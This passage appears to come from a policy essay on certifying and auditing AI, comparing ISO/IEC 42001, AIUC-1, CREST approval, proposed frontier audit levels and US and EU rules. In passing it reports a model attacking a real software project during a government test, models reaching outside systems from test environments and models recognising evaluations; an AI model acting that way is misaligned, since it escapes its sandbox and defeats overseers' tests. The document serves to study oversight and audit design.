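| Who wrote the text | ISO and the IEC | AIUC, a start-up | CREST, with its members |
| Who issues it | Private certification bodies, such as BSI | AIUC | CREST |
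| Who approves the testers | National accreditors, such as UKAS | AIUC, which also runs the technical tests | CREST |
| How often checks happen | Every year, with a full reassessment every third year | Yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter | No renewal period reported at launch |
| Main gap | How any particular model behaves | Whatever the vendor leaves out of scope | Whether a given AI system is secure |

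### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who audit it

ISO/IEC (2023) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company chooses its own scope, assesses its risks and picks controls to match. It sets its own criteria for acceptable AI risk, and must consider how its AI systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide, and the company can leave some out if it gives reasons. Its managers then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

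A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. A certification body may not sell AI consulting to a client or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name.

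Before the audit, the client must tell the certification body whether it will withhold anything, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certification body can't audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead. The rule is useful for AI, where developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, although the certification body would lose a fee by refusing the audit.

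The experience requirements suit people who audit management systems. Someone could meet them without having tried to get past a model's safeguards. The lead auditor normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027.

### Accreditors moved before the auditors had rules

The US accreditor, ANAB, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, according to ANSI. It granted its first accreditation that September, according to Sensiba, a later entrant. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024) reports that the accreditation went to Schellman, an American audit firm. This was nine months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared and ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 did. ANAB could move quickly because it already accredited bodies that audit other management systems.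 ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements.

UKAS took longer. It ran a pilot in which its assessors watched certification bodies at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. UKAS named seven bodies in the first group and had 12 more applicants in the second. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to gain UKAS's approval, though sources often date the news to January 2026, when the trade press reported it.

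BSI was the first body UKAS accredited to certify AI management systems. It already had Dutch accreditation for the same work, and Schellman had held its American accreditation for more than a year. One of those later articles, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), was therefore wrong to call the UKAS accreditation the world's first. BSI also gained ANAB's approval in March (BSI, 2026).

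An accreditor has to watch a certification body carry out real audits before accrediting it, so some early clients have to buy from a body that is not yet accredited. A-LIGN, another American audit firm, certified the AI video company Synthesia before gaining its own accreditation. A-LIGN then announced that its existing customers would have accredited certificates. This is a normal way to start a scheme, but buyers should check who issued a certificate and whether that body's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's warning about a "wild west" of unaccredited audit firms is reasonable, although BSI gains customers if buyers take it seriously.

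### What the certificate reveals about a model

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark", but notes that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. At least some of these certificates cover only part of a company's AI work.

The case for the certificate is that an outsider has checked whether somebody is responsible for AI risks and whether the company follows its own procedures. Corporate customers can ask for the same evidence from suppliers in many countries, and the certificate does not go out of date with each new model. Matt Gantley, chief executive of the accreditor UKAS, said in its announcement that accredited certification would play "an essential role in strengthening confidence", but UKAS gives no figures to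 support this. Synthesia's Alexandru Voica told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks while laws lagged behind.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has some value, but the standard does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers. Suppose one certified developer allows its chat service to answer at most 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, while another allows 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the first limit allows 10 harmful answers and the second allows 500. Both developers can pass the audit if they assess the risk, choose controls to match and get their managers' approval. An auditor might challenge the second limit if it conflicted with the law or the company's own policy.

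The standard also lets a developer keep its certificate after missing a limit it set for itself, as long as it notices the problem and deals with it properly. This is sensible for a management system, but it does little for a customer who was using the model at the time.

A bank that is thinking of buying a certified developer's model could draw these conclusions:

| The bank's question | What the certificate supports | What else to ask for |
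|---|---|---|
| Is anyone responsible for the risks of this model? | Yes, if the model is within the certificate's scope | The scope statement |
| Did the developer consider how the model could harm people? | It has a process for doing so | The impact assessment for this model |
| Will the developer respond to a serious failure? | It has a procedure | Records of how it handled earlier failures |
| Will the model refuse to write scam messages? | Nothing | Test results for the version on sale |
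| Is the model safer than an uncertified rival's? | Nothing | The same independent test of both models |

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a government test. This does not make Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a false pass, because the standard does not require a model to behave well in such a test. Someone who took the certificate as evidence about Mythos 5 would have relied on it for something it did not cover.

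ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to prevent this mistake by requiring every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. BSI was less careful in its November announcement, where it told companies that certification demonstrates their AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically". An audit can support a claim about the company's procedures, but that wording encourages buyers to draw conclusions about the systems themselves.

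Bologa reports that the European standards bodies published a separate standard for AI management in July 2026, covering how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. It is tied to particular duties in the AI Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for it. Large companies can follow both, but small ones may struggle to.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

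AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

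The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. An audit firm collects evidence about the agent's controls and writes the report, while AIUC attacks the agent to see how it responds. Schellman, the first approved auditor, describes thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every three months. The frequent tests are a strength because a yearly audit would miss most changes to an agent. AIUC also updates the text of the standard every quarter.

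The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, a platform it built, had gained the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered several kinds of failure, so the evidence about each kind may be modest. For example, if 100 tests involved prompt injection and the agent resisted every attack, the result would support a failure rate below about 3 per cent for similar attacks. The certificate does not cover KPMG's other AI tools.

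Some AIUC-1 requirements need no test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control that requires a company to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society sections, where documents alone can satisfy some of the controls. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide what to include. A buyer should therefore ask which model version, tools and data the auditors examined, and request the latest quarterly results.

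### One company in every role

In the market for hair dryers, the standard writer, the laboratory, the certifier and the accreditor can be four different organisations. AIUC fills all of these roles for AIUC-1 and also sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes AIUC helping clients find and close gaps before certification. ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow this if it amounted to consulting.

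AIUC's founders argue that if they certify a dangerous agent and it causes losses, their own insurance business will suffer. Chicago's fire insurers had the same reason to want UL's tests to be accurate. But the argument depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on policies issued by a partner insurer. If most of AIUC's insurance income comes that way, each certificate could bring in another commission while the partner bears most of the losses. The partner would then have the fire insurers' reason to want accurate tests, and would need the power to make AIUC tighten them.

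The vendor also chooses its own auditor. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that working with Schellman would make certification "faster and more efficient". Vendors' preference for speed may be harmless, but auditors who compete on speed have a reason to ask fewer questions. Running the technical tests centrally gives AIUC some protection against this, because a lenient auditor cannot change the results.

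*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC joined with a more established partner, the American accountants' association AICPA, to offer a joint certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

The AICPA is responsible for SOC 2, a type of report that many business customers already demand from software suppliers. An accountant examines a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. The accountant then issues an opinion on those controls, not a certificate. SOC 2 covers a company's general controls but not the risks specific to agents, so it complements a separate review of the agent. KPMG expects coming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to take account of AI.

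The link to SOC 2 could bring AIUC-1 the demand that Britain's c:cure scheme lacked. It would do less to reduce the conflicts of interest unless the AICPA, or another outside body, could approve AIUC-1's auditors and check AIUC's own tests. SOC 2 has had trouble with auditors too. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility.

### Approving the people who test AI security

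On 25 August 2026, CREST launched an approval for companies that test the security of systems built on generative AI. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST examines a company's technical skill, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The company must already hold CREST's approval for penetration testing (trying to break into a client's systems) or apply for both approvals together. In July, CREST had introduced a different standard for firms that use AI to do their testing.

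The new approval requires testers to consider the model along with its instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and other systems that act on its answers.

CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, argues that offering to test AI and being able to do it well "are two different things". Buyers do need help telling which companies can do it well. But the criteria Tarre lists do not include a measure of how many flaws a company misses. Testing companies on a practice system with planted weaknesses would provide one. CREST is also a membership body, so it has to be willing to turn away its own members. Its approval covers security testing, not testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice or deceives its users.

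Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42006 as a national standard, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2025). Its government also launched AI Verify in 2022, a set of technical tests and process checks that companies can run on their own systems. In ISO's terms, the result is a first-party declaration.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

None of these schemes gives an outsider deep access to a frontier developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that would. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. They also give rough cost estimates, which they warn are very uncertain.

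| Level | Time and cost | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with some filters on and off, and sight of the model's reasoning | Some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
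| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, and the power to remove all safeguards | Safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Any relevant system, decision or member of staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
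| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and checks on the computing hardware | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the developer followed its rules for releasing the model. The auditor would also check that the tested model is the one customers are using. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

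Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. For example, a developer's public service may have strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable internal model with few restrictions. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit also looks at the organisation, but under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors at AAL-2 and above would test the models and check the developer's claims against direct evidence.

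They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their January paper, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, which relied on an internal report, also looks much closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

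Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels. If six developers each released four models a year, an AAL-1 audit of every release would cost between $7.2 million and $14.4 million in total. Developers may be more reluctant to give outsiders access to trade secrets than to pay for an audit, and few people have the skills to use that access.

The levels could also mislead buyers, as the Common Criteria's assurance levels did. An AAL measures the depth of the audit, and an AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A developer that advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion would tell customers very little, so the level should always appear next to the finding. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

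### Who would approve frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues call for accredited auditors at AAL-2 and above. No accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors existed when their paper appeared, so they ask the evaluation community to create one with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A small team could then qualify in biology, for instance, without being expert in computer security, and a lead auditor could bring together several such teams.

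A community that approves its own members may be slow to remove a weak one. The second part of the plan is therefore a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Under the plan, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would also fund published reviews of audit quality.

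The rules on auditors' financial independence would become stricter at each level. AAL-2 auditors would need income from a range of clients and a waiting period before staff moved between auditing and industry. From AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The evidence from Gujarat suggests this requirement should start earlier, because AAL-1 auditors rely most on what the developer tells them and have the least access to check it.

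Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC, though being listed as a contributor does not mean endorsing every claim. They also know better than most what goes wrong when developers set the terms of an assessment. Developers can influence its timing and scope and whether the results are published, usually under contracts the public never sees.

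A single evaluator that objects to such terms may lose its access to the model. An association has a better chance of resisting them if its members agree on minimum terms and refuse to work for less. Brundage and colleagues list the new AI Evaluator Forum among the field's promising developments. Minimum terms from such a group would be most useful if they guaranteed enough time and access to do the work, and the right to publish an unfavourable result. They would have little effect if a developer could hire an evaluator outside the group.

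## When to make AI certification compulsory, and who should do the testing

A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for another, unless a law or a contract limits its choice. Governments have begun to set such limits, but they are making outside audits compulsory long before anyone can certify a frontier model. The table shows how far the main rules went by early December 2026.

| Rule | Must a developer hire an outside auditor? | Who checks the auditor's skill? | Must the AI pass before release? |
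|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to | Nobody | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, when it chooses one | No |
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency, if the auditor applies | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | Nobody before registration | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | No, it orders a study | The study covers possible licences | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some systems | National authorities | It must meet the Act's requirements |

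### An accord with deadlines but no test for auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A developer should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent board committee should hear from all of them and make sure problems are fixed.

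The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also argued for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

In December the companies agreed to a set of deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. Each then has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for settling what the auditor will check. An auditor could use that month to point out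 weaknesses in a draft, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the objection is correct. One company could keep its promise by giving a specialist team six months and access to its unreleased models, while another could keep it by paying a consultant to read documents for two weeks.

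### Illinois checks developers against their own rules

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July. It requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York also regulate large developers but have no equivalent requirement.

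The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but does not require a licence or accreditation. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the audit reasonably needs, though it can make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

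The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal duties, which include following its own published safety framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

Suppose one developer promises two outside attacks on its safeguards before each release and carries out only one. Another promises "appropriate testing" and runs one internal test. The auditor would have to report a deviation by the first developer and might find none by the second, even though the first did more. The FTC faced the same limit when it punished TRUSTe for broken promises.

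Illinois sensibly bans fees that depend on the result, but it still lets the developer choose its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. It also does not provide for a second team to repeat any of the work.

Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Published audit reports may put more pressure on developers than the fines, particularly if customers and journalists compare the reports.

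### California lists auditors and Virginia studies them

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks gain the status of independent verification organisation, though no developer has to hire one. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for this status and a procedure for withdrawing it. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so it will need the protections against capture that other standards committees lacked.

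The second law sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must disclose any accreditation they hold, but they don't have to be accredited. They cannot audit their own work or use staff who helped run the relevant part of the client's business in the previous 12 months. Each report must describe what the auditor could not assess. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

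Auditors must register, but nobody tests their skill first. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported the laws, overstates this requirement by describing it as licensing in its overview, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Even a register of auditors is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of biologists.

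Virginia has not decided whether to recognise auditors. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of whether the state should set up a framework for independent verification and, if so, whether licences would be feasible. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition hopes the report will lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due, and a year before California's register has to open. Illinois developers will therefore probably have to choose their first auditors without the criteria or the register to guide them.

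### Europe's standards came too late for its deadline

The EU AI Act is closer to traditional product certification. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and systems for these uses must meet the Act's requirements before they go on sale. But providers assess most of these systems themselves. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. Providers of the biometric systems can instead assess their own systems if they follow published European standards that cover all the requirements.

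The European Commission originally asked for those standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The EU later postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The delay spared companies from guessing what an assessor would accept. It also set an awkward precedent, because many of the people drafting the standards work for companies that benefit from a later deadline. As a partial remedy, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards don't arrive. A new law could set a date for using that power, so that a slow committee would lose control of the text instead of gaining another year.

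The EU treats general-purpose models differently. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

### The case for each approach

Supporters of early audits argue that a profession will not develop until somebody has to buy its services. Orange Book evaluations, for example, multiplied after government agencies had to use C2 systems. Auditors can also do useful work now. Several AI models reached real outside systems from test environments in 2026, and auditors can check whether a test environment has an internet connection without a theory of machine deception.

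The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) judges formal accreditation premature and would start with auditors' skills. It plans an £11 million fund for new methods and a consortium to work on a code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and rules on the information they should receive. An accreditor needs a settled method to judge a laboratory against. Without one, it may approve whichever firms have the best paperwork, and those firms would have a reason to resist better methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) sees benefits in outside assessment but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

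The case for government testing is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks. Officials can use classified information to judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a weapon, and they don't depend on the developer for future fees. A government can also demand access by law, while a private evaluator has to negotiate for it.

Others would leave the job to buyers and insurers. UL and ISO/IEC 27001 both spread for years mainly through private demand, and a private scheme can change its tests without waiting for a legislature. The industry association Chamber of Progress opposed Virginia's bill, which it described as a mandatory verification regime, because it saw no clear evidence that the bill would improve public safety. That objection is fair, because although Gujarat's trial is good evidence that better incentives make auditors more honest and can reduce pollution, nobody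 has run a similar trial on AI developers.

### Are the methods good enough?

Advocates of early audits and the UK government disagree less than they appear to, because they often mean different things by an audit. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, on the version it released, and whether managers acted on the results. This takes access and persistence, and the methods are similar to those used in other audits. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is much harder. METR and Anthropic could not even settle whether the July models had crossed a threshold.

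The weakness of AI evaluations is a good reason to delay a law that bans any model scoring above a fixed number on a test of deception, but not to delay the audits Illinois asks for, which are mostly of the first kind.

Handing the tests to a government would not make them more accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, but models may still recognise when it is testing them. Governments also have trouble keeping up, as the delays at the NSA and NIST showed. A government that wants its own companies to lead in AI may have reasons to be lenient, and a new administration can change its priorities. It is probably best to use government teams where secret knowledge matters most and private teams for most of the rest.

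Even with better methods, buyers and insurers would have little reason to pay for tests of whether an AI model can help someone build biological weapons.

### When a weak certificate does harm

A weak certificate is worse than none if it leads buyers to give up checks that work better. Suppose 100 unsafe products reach a market and buyers' own checks catch 60 of them, so 40 get through. A certifier then begins testing and catches 30 of the 100. If buyers keep checking as carefully as before, and their checks are independent of the certifier's, they catch 60 per cent of the remaining 70, and only 28 get through. If they rely on the certificate instead, 70 get through.

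The historical cases fit this pattern. TRUSTe's seal probably did harm, because visitors who trusted it may have been less careful. The card-payment scanners missed serious flaws, but a small shop that would otherwise never have tested its website may still be safer because it fixed a few others. Buyers can also be misled when there is no certificate, as the Pentagon found when it relied on contractors' own statements about their security.

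California's laws try to limit false confidence by requiring the agency to state that neither its criteria for verifiers nor its register amounts to an endorsement. Few customers will read that statement, and the form in which auditors give their results probably matters more. A report that describes what the auditor tested, what it found and what it could not examine is harder to misread than a badge, so auditors should issue a report when a test is immature.

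### Does an evaluator need a licence?

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Licensing testers would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified friend, and losing a licence would be a serious punishment for a tester. However, licensing works only if the authority can recognise good work and will withdraw licences from testers who do bad work. Anderson says no licence was ever withdrawn for bad work under ITSEC. Early licensing could also restrict the market to the firms that helped write the entry rules.

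The different kinds of approval deal with different problems:

- **Registration** lets the public see who the auditors are and gives people somewhere to complain.
- **Accreditation** for a narrow speciality is evidence that a team can do a particular test, if the accreditor watches the team work and gives it planted faults to find.
- **A licence** makes approval a legal condition of doing the work.

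The best reason to license evaluators is to make sure they work securely. A team that tests an unreleased model without its safeguards, or stores instructions for making a pathogen, could cause serious harm through carelessness. The UK institute's test in July 2026 led to an attack on a real software project. A licence for such work could cover how the team isolates models, protects data and reports accidents. Teams that only review documents would not need one.

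### Who pays if the auditor is wrong?

Liability proposals can protect the developer or the auditor. The first version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

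That would have created demand for certificates, because every developer would have wanted the protection. But developers would also have preferred the most lenient certifier, since an easy certificate would have given the same protection as a demanding one. In the signed law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in court but does not decide the case. This rule is better while the tests are immature, because a court can still examine how good the audit was.

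Auditors have a stronger claim to protection from liability. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage. If an auditor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay $1 billion, its expected cost is $1 million, which is more than the audit fee. A small non-profit might refuse the work or write a report too cautious to be useful, leaving the market to large firms with good lawyers.

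Full immunity would go too far, because it would give auditors less reason to follow up warning signs, which the EU's court required them to do in the breast-implant case. A reasonable compromise would cap damages for honest mistakes at a multiple of the audit fee and require the auditor to insure up to the cap. The cap would not apply if the auditor ignored clear warnings, invented results or hid a conflict of interest. Victims could still sue the developer, which caused the harm and normally has far more money. There is little direct evidence on how such a cap would affect audit quality, so it should expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it.

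### From disclosure to pass marks

A law can start by requiring only the checks auditors can already do, then add stricter duties as the methods improve. Each kind of test should move through the stages separately, because a test of whether a chatbot writes scam messages may be ready years before a test of whether a model deceives its developer.

| Stage | What the law requires | Who does the work | Condition for moving on |
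|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Developers publish their tests and results, and an outside auditor checks these statements every year | Any registered auditor that meets the rules on independence | Several teams can follow the same written method, and a blind trial reveals which of them find planted faults |
| 2. Approved testers | Developers have every major release tested and publish the findings, with no pass mark | Teams approved for that kind of test, with government teams for the most sensitive work | Different teams get matching results, and outsiders accept the reasons for a threshold |
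| 3. Pass marks | A developer cannot release a model to the public until it passes | The same teams, with surprise repeat tests | The pass mark stays only while the test still works |

**Disclosure** can begin immediately. Illinois's law is close to this stage, but it should also set a minimum amount of testing so that companies don't find it easier to comply by making vague promises. As a trial run, each of the six companies in the White House accord could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the access it will provide and the date it expects a report. These details would not reveal trade secrets, and a company's refusal to publish them would be informative.

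The first condition is meant to prevent testers from being approved on paperwork alone. The organisers should publish how many planted faults each team finds, and include a model with no planted faults to see which teams raise false alarms. If only one team can do the test well, the scheme is not ready for random assignment, and a government could pay to train others.

**Approved testers** should work under rules like Gujarat's on fees, random assignment and repeat tests. Using the earlier figure of 72 assessments a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean about 14 repeats, or roughly five in each of three specialities. Two years would produce only about ten pairs of results per speciality, too few to show how closely two teams normally agree. The scheme would therefore need extra trials on shared models, and this stage will probably last several years.

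There should also be enough testers before the law makes certification compulsory. Europe's medical-device rules and the American programme for defence contractors failed to ensure this. The agency in charge should publish every quarter how many testing teams are available and how many the scheme needs.

The first pass marks should cover narrow properties that can be tested repeatably, such as refusing plain requests for scam messages or blocking a test environment's access to the internet. Someone other than the developer has to justify each threshold by the harm it would prevent. Tests of deception should stay at the second stage as long as models may recognise that they are being tested.

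Companies could try to stop certification from becoming compulsory by keeping a condition from being met. The law should therefore give the decision to a public agency, which would review each kind of test every year and publish its reasons. If there are too few testers, the agency could fund more teams or borrow government staff. If developers are withholding access, it could fine them. If two competent teams still get very different results, the agency should wait before making certification compulsory.

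The agency should also be able to move a test back a stage. If a new generation of models recognises the test, or someone publishes an easy way to train for it, the agency should suspend the pass mark within weeks. The developer would still have to run the test and publish the result, so buyers could see the evidence even without a certificate. Until the scheme has a new test, existing models would need a temporary rule, such as keeping their safeguards at the level they had when they last passed.
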